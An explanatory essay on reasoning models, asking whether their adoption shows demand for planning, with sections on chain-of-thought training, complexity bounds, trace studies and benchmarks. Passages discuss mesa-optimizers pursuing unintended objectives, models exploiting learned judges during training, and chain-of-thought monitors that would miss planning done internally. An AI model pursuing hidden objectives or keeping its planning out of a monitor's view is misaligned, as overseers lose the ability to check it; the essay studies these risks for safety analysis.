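# The shift to reasoning models as evidence of demand for deliberation in AI

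## Reasoning models and the argument from their adoption

A reasoning model is a language model trained, usually by reinforcement learning, to work through a problem at length before giving its answer. OpenAI popularised the idea with o1 in September 2024. The Chinese developer DeepSeek released R1 about four months later and published its training method. In *Controlling Reasoning Effort in LLMs*, the machine-learning writer Raschka (2026) describes such models as a standard part of new releases.

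Reasoning models cost more to run than models that answer at once, and they take longer. Some readers infer that developers and their customers must want deliberation, meaning serial computation spent on a question before answering it, badly enough to pay for it. It is then easy to make a further inference about safety policy, that a developer would fall behind its rivals if it limited how much its models plan and they did not. This second inference deserves checking because safety researchers have been suggesting limits of roughly this kind since 2019.

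### From tokens to written reasoning

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, each a word or a piece of a word. To produce one token, the network runs once from input to output, which is called a forward pass. It processes all the text so far through a fixed stack of layers and outputs a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The software picks one token, adds it to the text, and runs the network again on the longer text. In this basic scheme, an answer of 500 tokens takes 500 forward passes.

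A model that must answer with its next token has only one pass through its fixed stack of layers to work out the answer. If it first writes down intermediate results, later passes can build on them. This intermediate text is the model's written reasoning, or chain of thought.

Researchers first got much of this benefit by prompting alone. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a cafeteria that has 23 apples, uses 20 for lunch and buys 6 more. The model answered 27 when its prompt included a solved problem with only the answer. When the prompt also showed the working for that problem, the model wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, which is correct. With eight worked examples in the prompt, PaLM 540B, a large Google model of the time, set a record on GSM8K, a benchmark of mathematical word problems. The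 gains appeared only in models of around 100 billion parameters or more, and on one-step problems they were tiny or negative.

Wei and colleagues also ran two controls. In one, the model wrote a row of dots before answering, which gave it extra tokens but no reasoning. In the other, it wrote its reasoning after the answer. In both, it scored about the same as it did with no reasoning, so for these models the benefit depended on what the steps contained and on writing them before the answer.

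However, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, observed in a 2025 primer that simply prompting models such as the original GPT-4 to reason for longer brings sharply diminishing returns. A prompted model can write text that resembles a worked solution, but its developers had not trained it at scale on whether its long reasoning reached the right answer, as they do with reasoning models. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), which announced o1, reports that reinforcement learning taught the model to correct its mistakes, split hard steps into easier ones and change approach when the current one fails.

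### The training recipe

Training starts with pretraining, in which an algorithm adjusts the network's weights so that it predicts the next token across a very large body of text. This produces a base model with broad knowledge but no particular tendency to solve problems. Next comes reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems, a program scores the attempts, and the algorithm makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. OpenAI has kept the details of o1 private, so the fullest public account from that period is *DeepSeek-R1* (2025).

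DeepSeek's researchers began with an experimental model, R1-Zero, which they trained from a base model without showing it any human-written solutions. They instructed the model, through a template, to put its reasoning between one pair of tags and its answer between another. The reward had two equally weighted parts, one for a correct answer and one for keeping to the format. In mathematics, a rule compared the final answer with the known result, and in programming, a compiler ran the code against test cases. The researchers did not score the reasoning. They avoided using a second neural network as a judge because models learn to exploit such judges in long training runs.

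For each question the model wrote 16 attempts. If attempt *i* earned reward rᵢ, the algorithm gave it an "advantage" Aᵢ, which compares it with the rest of its group:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose 4 of the 16 attempts are correct and earn 1, and the other 12 earn 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each correct attempt gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. The algorithm then raises the probability of the tokens in the correct attempts and lowers the probability of those in the wrong ones, within bounds that keep each update small. When all 16 succeed or all 16 fail, the rewards are equal and the question provides no signal.

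Over 10,400 training steps, R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition for strong school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its responses also grew longer, although no reward depended on length. The model began to check its results and explore alternatives, and at one point its use of the word "wait" rose suddenly. Response length depended partly on the limit the researchers set. When they raised the maximum from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens at step 8,200, both accuracy and response length jumped.

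R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. For R1, DeepSeek added several thousand examples of conversational reasoning, further training on ordinary tasks, a second round of reinforcement learning for helpfulness and harmlessness, and a reward for keeping to one language. DeepSeek kept the language reward even though it slightly lowered performance, because people prefer reasoning they can read.

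Training models to reason did not require a large budget at first. Epoch AI cites an estimate that R1's reinforcement learning cost about $1 million, while leading developers often spent tens of millions on pretraining a single model. It expected reinforcement-learning budgets to grow by orders of magnitude. The more persistent expense is running the models, since every question now requires a long series of extra forward passes.

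### Reasoning effort

Developers let customers adjust that expense through a reasoning effort setting, which controls how much a model reasons before it answers. In OpenAI's guide for programmers, the values range from "none" through "low", "medium" and "high" to "max", though each model supports only some of them. OpenAI suggests "none" for voice applications, fast retrieval and classification, and the top settings for long research tasks and difficult coding. A response may use from a few hundred to tens of thousands of reasoning tokens, which customers cannot see but pay for as output.

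The setting influences how much a model reasons but doesn't fix the amount. Anthropic's *Steering thinking*, the equivalent guide for the Claude models, says that the model decides for each request whether to reason and for how long, and that no level guarantees reasoning on every request. *Exstill* (2026), a paper on a processor for running language models, reports that DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash averages 67.1% on eight reasoning benchmarks at an effort of 25 and 76.3% at an effort of 100, where it writes about two and a half times as many tokens.

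OpenAI recommends its "low" effort setting for uses that involve planning, search or multi-step decisions when speed and cost matter. Low-effort reasoning can therefore still involve planning, since the setting controls how much a model reasons, not what kind of reasoning it does.

### Why anyone would limit planning

Planning means considering possible courses of action and choosing among them by their expected results. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) is the classic statement of why planning might be dangerous in a trained network. It defines an optimizer as a system that searches internally through possible outputs or plans for those that score well on an objective represented inside it. Training searches over a network's weights, and it might find a network that runs a search of its own. Such a network,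 which the paper calls a mesa-optimizer, would pursue whatever objective happened to produce good results in training, which may not be the one the developers intended. The paper gives the example of an agent rewarded for reaching the door of a maze, in training mazes where every door is red. The agent may have learned to seek doors or to seek red things, and the developers cannot tell which from its score. In a maze with blue doors and red furniture, it might competently go to the furniture instead of the door.

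Hubinger and colleagues expected learned search to become more attractive as tasks grow more varied. In their toy model, training divides a total optimization power P among N kinds of situation, each needing its own policy. Enabling the network to do an amount x of search when it runs uses f(x) of that power, and the rest is spread over all N situations, so each one receives (P − f(x))/N + x. As N grows, the first term shrinks but x does not. The same reasoning suggests that developers could make learned search less likely by training systems on narrow tasks, restricting their size or their ability to store and reread intermediate results, penalising computation time, or supplying a hand-written search procedure so the network has less need to learn one. They thought the time penalty also had a drawback, since a learned search that did arise under it would be more likely to settle on an easy-to-compute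 proxy for the intended objective. Their argument was theoretical, and they wrote that systems at the time did not produce dangerous mesa-optimizers.

Reasoning models go against most of this advice. Developers train them on wide ranges of problems, give them far more computation when they run, and let them write down intermediate results and read them back. A search carried out in written text may not pose the same danger as one hidden in a network's activations, since people can read the text. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) cites evidence that on hard enough tasks the written reasoning becomes a necessary part of the computation, so a monitor can watch it for signs of intended misbehaviour. It also warns that designs which reason without writing could remove that opportunity. A developer might therefore keep its models' planning in text, as well as limit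 how much they plan.

### What a choice reveals

The economist Paul Samuelson introduced revealed preference in 1938 as a way to learn what people value from what they buy. If a commuter regularly pays £7 for an express train instead of £4 for a slow one that takes 20 minutes longer, an observer can infer that the express is worth at least £3 more to her.

The inference requires that the passenger have a real alternative. If the slow train no longer stops at her station, an observer cannot tell from her ticket how she values speed. She also has to know the costs, which she may not if she taps a card at the gate without checking the fare. Nothing else can be forcing her choice, such as an employer who insists on a nine o'clock start that only the express can meet. Even when all these conditions hold, her choice shows only that she prefers the express as a whole. If it also has more seats,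 the observer cannot yet conclude that she was paying for speed.

Each condition has a counterpart in the market for AI. The alternative, a model that answers at once, is no longer available in part of the range. According to OpenAI's guide, GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol do not accept the "none" setting. As for costs, *The Reasoning Tax* (2026), a study of what reasoning models charge for, found that reasoning tokens made up a median of 94.7% of the cost of runs with reasoning switched on. Customers usually cannot read the text they are paying for, and they learn the amount only afterwards. Defaults complicate the third condition. *Exstill* lists the open models Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 as set to maximum effort unless the user changes it, so using them at that setting may involve little choice.

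Developers also make choices, under pressure from one another. A developer that adopts reasoning because its customers would otherwise leave is still responding to demand, though indirectly, whereas copying a rival on a hunch shows only that the developer guessed reasoning was worth adopting.

### The argument in four premises

Set out in full, the argument from adoption runs:

1. Developers could have kept selling models that answer at once.
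2. They paid heavily to move to extended reasoning.
3. They did so because extended reasoning pays, in capability and in revenue.
4. What pays is planning, or something close enough to it that limits on planning would forfeit the gain.

Therefore a developer that accepted such limits alone would fall behind. If the limits also bound all its rivals, the developer would have no unrestricted competitor to fall behind.

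Evidence on the first premise comes from which models without reasoning developers kept selling, which of those they kept improving, and whether any developer tried to go back to such models. Hybrid products are also relevant. *Exstill* describes GPT-5 as sending each request either to a fast model or to one that reasons more deeply, so its maker kept both kinds of model in use.

The second premise concerns budgets, prices and delay. Developers pay for training, but customers pay part of the cost of running the model, since OpenAI and Anthropic both bill reasoning tokens as output. A developer's spending on computers therefore overstates what it gave up unless one subtracts the customers' payments.

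For the third premise, the cleanest evidence on capability comes from comparing the same model with reasoning switched on and off, task by task, because averages can hide differences between tasks. When OpenAI had human trainers compare answers from o1-preview, an early version of o1, and its older model GPT-4o, the trainers preferred o1-preview by a wide margin in data analysis, coding and mathematics, but not on some natural-language tasks. Evidence on revenue has to come from what people use and pay for when both kinds of model are available.

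The fourth premise has the least direct evidence, because planning isn't priced separately. Several accounts of the technology support it. *o1 a technical primer* describes o1 as trained to search implicitly through its chain of thought, with no explicit search algorithm. The survey *The Periodic Table of LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes reinforcement learning for reasoning as learning to search, allocate computation and verify. But OpenAI's guide lists planning alongside using tools, inspecting alternatives and recovering from ambiguity, and in the cafeteria problem the written steps only carried a subtotal from one line to the next. Testing the premise requires theory about what extra serial computation makes possible, and experiments that restrict the weighing of alternatives while leaving the rest of the reasoning in place.

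## Why longer serial computation helps, and when it counts as planning

Theorists have proved that models cannot solve a range of problems in one forward pass but can solve them by writing out intermediate results, which largely explains why extended reasoning helps on some tasks. The proofs give less support to the claim that the benefit comes from planning, because most of them concern long calculations in which the solver has no choices to make.

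### What one forward pass can compute

Nearly all current language models are transformers, networks in which each layer lets every position in the text use information from the positions before it. Each layer can use only what the layer below has computed, so a transformer with 80 layers has 80 rounds of computation, each building on the last. A longer prompt adds positions to process in parallel, but no more rounds. When the model writes a token, that token enters the next pass at the bottom layer, so another 80 layers can build on a result that took the first 80 to compute.

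Complexity theorists describe this kind of limit with a class of problems called TC⁰. A problem is in TC⁰ if circuits of one fixed depth can solve it at every input length n, using a number of gates that grows no faster than some fixed power of n. The gates compute AND, OR, NOT and majority, which outputs 1 when more than half of its inputs are 1. Such circuits can count or add a long list of numbers because those tasks split into parts that run in parallel. According to the overview *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), essentially all known results put transformers that answer without written reasoning inside TC⁰.

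Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how this changes when a transformer may write t(n) intermediate tokens on an input of length n. They write CoT(t(n)) for the set of problems it can then solve, and place it between two standard classes:

TIME(t(n)) ⊆ CoT(t(n)) ⊆ SPACE(t(n) + log n)

On the left are the problems that a Turing machine, the usual mathematical model of a computer, solves in about t(n) steps. On the right are those it solves with about t(n) + log n cells of memory. To prove the left-hand side, Merrill and Sabharwal designed a transformer that carries out one step of the machine with each token it writes. They also showed that a Turing machine can imitate the transformer in about t(n)² + n² steps. Together these bounds give different answers for different numbers of written steps:

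| Written steps | Roughly, for n = 1,000 | Problems within reach |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | At most TC⁰ |
| Logarithmic | 10 | At most those solvable with logarithmic memory |
| Linear | 1,000 | Includes everything a finite-state automaton can do (a machine that reads symbols one by one and remembers which of a fixed set of states it is in) |
| Quadratic | 1,000,000 | Includes deciding whether a path of one-way links joins two points |
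| Polynomial | Any fixed power of 1,000 | Exactly P, the problems a computer can solve in polynomial time |

A logarithmic number of steps adds so little because a short chain has few possible contents. If each step writes a 0 or a 1, ten steps allow only 1,024 chains, and a circuit can try them all at once and keep the consistent one. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) uses this argument to lower the bound for logarithmic steps to TC⁰. In theory, then, written steps help a transformer only if their number grows faster than the logarithm of the input length.

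These results concern idealised transformers, and they show that suitable weights exist, not that training would find them. The gaps between the classes also depend on conjectures, such as that TC⁰ does not contain all of P. *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer* (Chen, Peng and Wu, 2024) avoids the conjectures for one task, in which the network applies L functions in sequence and each function needs the previous result. It proves that a transformer with L layers cannot do this on long enough inputs unless its internal vectors grow with the input, while a single layer can do it easily with written steps. But the inputs would have to be far longer than any real prompt. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (Kurtulush, 2026) calculates that for a 28-layer model, failure is guaranteed only once the prompt's length is a number with more than 10³⁴ digits. Evidence about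 prompts of ordinary length has to come from experiments.

### Twenty moves with five cups

A version of the cup game shows why parallel work cannot fully replace serial work. Five cups stand in a row, with a coin under the cup in position 1. Someone rearranges the row in 20 moves, and the solver has the full list. The first four moves are below, and each entry gives the cup's new position.

| Old position | Move 1 | Move 2 | Move 3 | Move 4 |
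|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 2 | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| 4 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 1 |
| 5 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 2 |

The coin goes from 1 to 3, then to 5, 2 and 4. Each lookup is easy, but the solver does not know which row to read for move 3 until he has finished move 2. After 20 lookups he has the answer. A transformer can do the same by writing the coin's position after every move, so each forward pass has to do only one lookup.

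Helpers can speed this up. One helper combines moves 1 and 2 while another combines moves 3 and 4. The second helper doesn't know where the coin will be when her moves begin, so she works out all five cases: 1 goes to 3, 2 to 1, 3 to 5, 4 to 2 and 5 to 4. The first helper finds that the coin reaches 5 after two moves, so it must be at 4 after four. Repeated pairing reduces 20 moves to 10, then 5, 3, 2 and 1. This takes five rounds instead of 20, but requires 19 combinations with five cases each.

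Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth*, found the same pattern for chains of pointers, where each item gives the location of the next. The number of layers a transformer needs grows with the logarithm of the number of hops, so about six layers are enough for 20 hops. Parallel work shortens the job a great deal, but under the usual conjectures it can't reduce it to a fixed number of rounds, and a million moves with the cups would still take 20. This limit doesn't apply to every list of moves. If each move only slid the row along by some number of places, the helpers could add up all the slides at once, in any order.

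Li and colleagues trained small transformers on the cup problem, which mathematicians call composing permutations of five items. The transformers solved it when they wrote out intermediate steps, but without those steps their accuracy mostly stayed around 20%, the same as guessing among five positions. As a control, the researchers trained a network to predict the intermediate results without letting it write them down and read them back. It did much worse than the transformers that wrote out their steps, so the advantage did not come merely from richer training data.

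He, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Ceiling of a Task*, measured how many moves a single pass can follow, using a related problem with 60 possible arrangements. Networks with 2, 4 and 8 layers kept track for about 8, 30 and 110 moves. Networks that had learned to write out each step solved every length tested, up to 128 moves, but fell to chance when the researchers replaced the written steps with filler. When the researchers did the same to open reasoning models of up to 32 billion parameters, scores on mathematics benchmarks fell by 52 to 82 percentage points. This result is weaker evidence because those models had learned to rely on their written reasoning, and a model trained to answer directly might have lost less.

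Most everyday questions do not resemble the example of 20 moves with five cups. Liu, Preechakul and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* that mathematical reasoning, physical simulation and sequential decisions all require serial computation in the general case. They concede that a parallel method may solve most cases that arise in practice, or come close enough to the right answer. Kurtulush's results are consistent with this, since written reasoning added 54 to 68 points on mathematics but at most 5 on two sets of mostly factual questions.

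### Four kinds of work

Following the coin takes a long series of steps but no planning, because the solver never compares options. Extended reasoning can include at least four kinds of work, which are easiest to tell apart in a single task. Suppose a company asks a model to move its customer database to a new server.

| Kind of work | Example |
|---|---|
| Calculation | Copying 600 gigabytes at 100 megabytes a second will take 100 minutes |
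| Checking | The new server has 40,000 fewer records than the old one, so something has gone wrong |
| Backtracking | The export tool cannot read one of the tables, so the model goes back and tries another tool |
| Choosing actions by expected results | Copying everything tonight would lock customers out for two hours, while copying in stages would keep the site open but risk losing some orders, so the model picks tonight |

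Only the last of these clearly counts as planning. Backtracking is a borderline case. A model that tries several solutions to a puzzle and keeps the one that works is already searching under Hubinger and colleagues' definition of an optimizer, although its objective concerns only the puzzle. A developer could therefore limit only the weighing of actions by their effects in the world, or could also limit trying out alternatives. The broader limit would interfere with far more ordinary problem-solving.

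Planning sometimes requires deliberation. Liu and colleagues prove that good choices require serial computation in certain decision problems where each action changes the situation for the next. But the argument from adoption depends on the converse, that when deliberation helps, it helps because of planning. This does not follow, because deliberation could also help for other reasons.

### What researchers find in reasoning traces

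Researchers can learn what the extra steps contain by reading the written reasoning, or trace, and labeling its parts. Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, did this for two small models, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, while training both to play Countdown, a game in which the player combines a set of numbers to reach a target. Given 25, 30, 3 and 4 and a target of 32, one solution is (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. After identical reinforcement learning, Qwen solved about 60% of the puzzles and Llama about 30%.

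The researchers counted four behaviours in the traces: verification, backtracking, setting subgoals, and backward chaining, which means starting from the target and working towards the available numbers. Qwen's improvement coincided with a rise in verification and backtracking, while Llama showed little of either. To test whether the behaviours caused the difference, they trained Llama on examples that displayed them, then repeated the reinforcement learning. Llama then matched Qwen, and it did equally well when all the example solutions were wrong, as long as they displayed the right behaviours. Examples with an empty chain of thought, or one full of placeholder tokens, left Llama at roughly 30 to 35%.

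These examples showed Llama all four behaviours, but reinforcement learning strengthened only verification and backtracking, while subgoal setting and backward chaining became rarer. The two that declined are the closest of the four to planning, since both organise the work around a result the solver wants. Gandhi and colleagues chose Countdown partly because it calls for planning and search, which makes the decline more surprising. But a puzzle with a handful of numbers may be too short for planning to help much, and each of the two behaviours persisted when the examples combined it with backtracking alone.

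Larger comparisons also find more checking and exploring in reasoning models. *Schoenfeld's Anatomy of Mathematical Reasoning by Language Models* (2025) divides mathematical solutions into episodes such as analysis, exploration, execution and verification. Models without extended reasoning spent most of their text on execution, while reasoning models spread theirs across all the episode types and often alternated between exploring and checking.

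More backtracking is not always better. *The Shape of Overthinking* (Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi, 2026) labelled 6,000 traces from one model's attempts at competition mathematics. Correct solutions often contained an isolated early correction, whereas wrong ones more often contained repeated changes of approach late in the trace. Those late changes use tokens that customers pay for, though they may be a symptom of a hard problem rather than the cause of the failure.

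Studies that report "planning" often mean something narrower than choosing among actions. *Reasoning Patterns for Efficient AI Coding* (2026) sorts the contents of 3,376 programming traces into eight types of action. One is "implementation planning", which covers laying out the detailed steps and logic of a program. A programmer may do that after making the only real choice, or when there was no choice to make.

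*To CoT or not to CoT?* (2024) also uses "planning" in a restricted sense, but it is a rare attempt to measure how much a plan helps. Models were asked to turn each mathematical word problem into a short computer program, which served as the plan. The model then either answered directly from the program or worked through it step by step in text, or ordinary software ran it. On many of the problems, most of the gain over answering directly without a plan came from carrying out the steps, and only a minor part came from having the plan. In most settings, software carried out the steps better than written reasoning did. The experiments used prompted models that predated reasoning models, and they left out long-horizon planning, where a plan would presumably matter most.

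*LongCoT*, a benchmark of 2,500 problems in chemistry, mathematics, computer science, chess and logic, comes closer to that kind of task. Each problem has a short statement and an answer that a program can check, but solving it takes tens to hundreds of thousands of tokens of reasoning. The steps depend on one another, and leading models can manage each step in isolation, so a wrong answer suggests that the model failed to keep a long chain of reasoning coherent. At release, GPT 5.2 scored 9.8% and Gemini 3 Pro 6.1%, though OpenAI and Google have since released stronger models. *LongCoT* describes planning as an essential part of the skill, but here planning means organising one's own reasoning. A chess problem may also require comparing moves by their consequences, but the score doesn't show whether a model chose a bad move or lost track of the pieces.

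### Planning that does not appear in the text

All of these counts treat the trace as a record of the computation, but the trace can be a poor record. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) examines reasoning traces from a counting task. In 434 of 697 wrong answers, the number the model gave did not follow from the visible reasoning. Some traces contained no arithmetic, and in others the model only confirmed a number that had appeared before any counting. Because this sample includes only wrong answers, it probably overstates how often this happens. But the traces for 30 of the 80 correct answers on the longest lists also contained no actual counting.

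This is compatible with He and colleagues' theorems, which imply that on a sufficiently serial problem the written steps must carry information that the answer depends on, but not that a reader could understand them. On easier problems the steps don't have to carry that information, and the text may have little to do with how the model found its answer. The wording can also change while the behaviour continues. Late in training, Gandhi and colleagues' Qwen model stopped writing remarks such as "which is too high" and tried one combination after another until it found a solution. A program that looks for verbal signs of checking would have missed that the model was still checking.

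A model can also plan without extended reasoning. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey et al., Anthropic, 2025) traced the internal activity of Claude 3.5 Haiku as it completed a rhyming couplet. The first line ended in "grab it", and the model ended the second with "rabbit". The researchers found activity representing "rabbit" and "habit" before the model had written any of the second line. When they suppressed the "rabbit" activity, the model wrote a different line that led up to "habit". The model had more than one ending available and built the line to reach the one it had selected.

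This planning covers only a single line of verse, and choosing a rhyme is a long way from comparing the effects of actions in the world. How much further such internal planning could go depends partly on the model's depth. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) proved in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* that a 32-layer transformer with the right weights can decide in one pass whether a path joins two points in a network of up to 128 points. Finding out whether a goal is reachable is a basic part of planning. However, their construction needs n³ blank tokens as working space for a network of n points, or about 2.1 million tokens for 128 points.

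Training is another obstacle. *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* (2025) reports that models can learn to link several facts without writing anything down, but that longer chains of facts require more layers and far more training data. For now, carrying out a long plan takes fewer resources when the model writes out its reasoning. Recurrent depth, a design that sends data through the same layers several times, could change that.

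### Limiting one without the other

Capping deliberation would be a poor way to limit planning. *Reasoning about Reasoning* (2026) lists proven minimum lengths for written reasoning on particular problems. For one idealised type of transformer, multiplying numbers and deciding whether a string contains an odd or even number of ones both take a number of steps that grows at least in proportion to the length of the input. A tight cap would therefore prevent the model from doing long calculations that involve no choice. The decision about when to copy the database took one sentence and would fit under almost any cap, and the rhyme needed no written reasoning.

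A developer could instead restrict the content of reasoning and leave its length alone. It could train a model not to compare courses of action by their wider effects, and ask a person to make those choices, while the model continued to calculate and check its work. The effect on performance would depend heavily on where the developer drew the line. In Gandhi and colleagues' experiments, Llama solved about half as many puzzles without the four behaviours as with them, so a broad limit that also ruled out checking and backtracking would greatly reduce performance even on a small puzzle. A narrow limit might have had little effect there, because reinforcement learning was already making subgoals and backward chaining rarer. Either limit would be harder to enforce than to state, because a monitor that reads only the text would miss choices like the one between "rabbit" and "habit".

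The demand for deliberation thus seems to be a demand for planning much more in some kinds of work than in others. In mathematics problems with definite answers, most of the benefit probably comes from calculating, checking and recovering from errors. Programming is similar when tests can quickly show whether the code works. Planning should matter more when a model works for hours or days on a task with many possible routes and mistakes that are hard to undo. The laboratory evidence is also thinnest for such tasks. A useful experiment would apply Gandhi and colleagues' method to tasks of that length, training otherwise identical models with and without examples of comparing actions by their results.

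## Benchmark results with reasoning switched on and off

Among the public evidence, tests of the same model with extended reasoning on and off come about the closest to an experiment on deliberation. Reasoning raises scores enormously in competition mathematics, substantially on broad collections of tasks, and much less on long software jobs, where planning should matter most.

### One model in two modes

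Artificial Analysis, a company that tests language models, combines the results of several benchmarks into a score called the Intelligence Index. According to *Thinking Models Solve Bigger Problems*, a review of 2025 from the education company DeepLearning.AI, Google's Gemini 3 Flash scored 71 on the index with reasoning and 55 without it. With reasoning, the model generated 160 million tokens to complete the benchmarks, about 22 times the 7.4 million it generated without it. Each of the 16 extra points took about 9.5 million additional tokens on average.

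GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July 2026, allows a finer comparison because it has five levels of effort as well as an off setting. Artificial Analysis' *Grok 4.6 vs GPT-5.6 Sol* lists these results:

| Setting | Index score (version 4.3) | Output tokens per task |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning off | 28 | Not listed |
| Low | 34 | 4,000 |
| Medium | 39 | 8,000 |
| High | 42 | 13,000 |
| Extra high | 44 | 20,000 |
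| Max | 47 | 29,000 |

Reasoning raised the score by as much as 19 points, and by 6 at the low setting. Going from low to medium added 5 points and used about 4,000 more tokens per task, while going from extra high to max added 3 points and used about 9,000 more. The score of 28 is the least certain of the six because Artificial Analysis lists no token count or cost for it and may have estimated it.

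GPT-6 Astra scored 53 at maximum effort when Artificial Analysis (2026) tested it in September. Its reasoning cannot be switched off, so there is no score without reasoning to compare this with.

Scores from different versions of the index cannot be compared. GPT-5.6 Sol at maximum effort scores 47 on version 4.3 but 61 on version 4.1.1, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-5.6 Sol vs GLM-5.2*. The company replaces tests once leading models do too well on them. In June 2026, for example, Artificial Analysis (2026) dropped IFBench, a test of following instructions, and gave more weight to long tasks with tools. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 60 with reasoning off when Artificial Analysis (2025) tested it on an older version. Comparing that score with the 47 would wrongly suggest that a 2025 model without reasoning beats GPT-5.6 Sol at maximum effort.

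The two modes run under slightly different rules, even for the same model version. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* limits models without reasoning to 16,384 output tokens, while reasoning models may write as many as their developers allow. Some of the measured gain could come from this difference, though most answers without reasoning are probably far shorter than the limit.

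### Gains by type of task

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek's technical report on a small model called Flash and a large one called Pro, gives results for each benchmark separately. These are some of the scores for Pro:

| Benchmark | Off | High | Max | Gain, off to max |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apex Shortlist (very hard mathematics) | 9.2 | 85.5 | 90.2 | 81.0 |
| HMMT 2026 (mathematics competition) | 31.7 | 94.0 | 95.2 | 63.5 |
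| MRCR (finding passages in very long texts) | 44.7 | 83.3 | 83.5 | 38.8 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming problems) | 56.8 | 89.8 | 93.5 | 36.7 |
| GPQA Diamond (PhD-level science questions) | 72.9 | 89.1 | 90.1 | 17.2 |
| SimpleQA-Verified (short factual questions) | 45.0 | 46.2 | 57.9 | 12.9 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (jobs on a computer's command line) | 59.1 | 63.3 | 67.9 | 8.8 |
| SWE Verified (fixing faults in real software) | 73.6 | 79.4 | 80.6 | 7.0 |
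| MMLU-Pro (academic knowledge) | 82.9 | 87.1 | 87.5 | 4.6 |
| SWE Pro (harder software work) | 52.1 | 54.4 | 55.4 | 3.3 |

The results at the top of the table fit the theory about serial computation. On competition problems, reasoning can also make up for a smaller network. At maximum effort, Flash scored 94.8 on HMMT, about three times what Pro scored with reasoning off. Reasoning did not make up for size on SimpleQA-Verified, where Flash at maximum effort scored 34.1 and Pro without reasoning scored 45.0. A model cannot work out a fact it never stored, and a larger network stores more facts.

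DeepSeek's results suggest that these gaps overstate what reasoning adds. With reasoning off, the larger model, Pro, scored 31.7 on HMMT while Flash scored 40.8, and Pro also did worse on another set of olympiad problems. Pro should have scored higher if the off mode showed everything a network can do without extended reasoning. The score probably depends a good deal on how a developer trained that mode, and a company that sold only direct answers would train it harder.

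The software results in the lower half of the table are harder to interpret. In these tests the model works as an agent, taking many turns, using tools such as a command line, and seeing the result of each action before choosing the next. Planning should help with this kind of work, but reasoning added only 3 to 9 points. DeepSeek also tested outside models on 30 tasks from its own engineers' daily work. Claude Opus 4.5 completed 70% of them with reasoning off and 73% with it on, a difference of one task.

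Agents with reasoning switched off still deliberate, because each turn builds on the one before. In *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026) report that GPT-5.6 Luna, another OpenAI model, needed an average of 21.5 calls per task with reasoning off and 5.4 at low effort, on tasks that it solved at every setting. Running it with reasoning off also cost 4.6 times as much as at low effort, because every call processes the growing history of the job again. With reasoning off, Luna did much of the work through a longer series of actions instead of in the text before each action.

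*The Reasoning Tax* compares gains with what they cost in tokens. Its measure divides the gain in accuracy, in percentage points, by the factor by which the number of tokens grew:

score = (A₁ − A₀) / (T₁ / T₀)

A₁ and T₁ are the accuracy and average token count with reasoning, and A₀ and T₀ are the same measures without it. In the study, a ratio above 1 counts as efficient. Gemini 3 Flash's results on the Intelligence Index would give 16 / 21.6, or about 0.74. Across 151 test runs, competition mathematics had the highest average ratio, and programming problems and instruction-following also averaged above 1. MMLU-Pro and GPQA Diamond had low averages.

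The threshold of 1 is a convention, as the study notes, and reasoning can help substantially even when the score is low. DeepSeek V4 Pro at high effort scores only 0.68 on GPQA Diamond, where DeepSeek measured a gain of 16 points. A hospital might pay for that gain when checking a diagnosis, but a company would not pay for it to sort email. The measure is more useful for comparing levels of effort within one model. When GPT-5.2 went from medium to extra high effort, its score fell from 8.0 to 3.8 on AIME 2025 and from 1.3 to 0.3 on MMLU-Pro.

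In August 2025 Epoch AI compared reasoning and non-reasoning models on the benchmarks in its collection that had results for both. Reasoning models did no better on about 10% of the benchmarks, and they scored more than five percentage points higher on most of the rest. Reasoning made little difference on GeoBench, where the model guesses where someone took a photograph, or on a benchmark of creative fiction. Epoch suspected that weak vision holds models back with photographs, and that developers find it hard to score stories automatically and so to train on them. But it also found counterexamples to these explanations. Reasoning models did better on average on a different visual test, and several of them beat GPT-4.5 on a test of inventive open-ended answers, even though OpenAI probably trained GPT-4.5 with more compute.

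### The gain measured in training compute

Percentage-point gains on different tests are hard to compare. OpenAI's o1-preview beat GPT-4o by 43 points on AIME 2024 and by 22 on GPQA Diamond, but the first gain is not necessarily twice as impressive. Epoch's August 2025 analysis therefore converts scores into a compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which training compute would have to grow to match the benefit of a new method.

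Epoch began with the training compute and benchmark scores of OpenAI's GPT models. It fitted a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve, that predicts the score s from the compute C. It then took the score of a reasoning model, read off the compute C* at which the curve reaches that score, and divided by the compute C₀ that went into the model's counterpart without reasoning:

gain = C* / C₀, where s(C*) = the reasoning model's score

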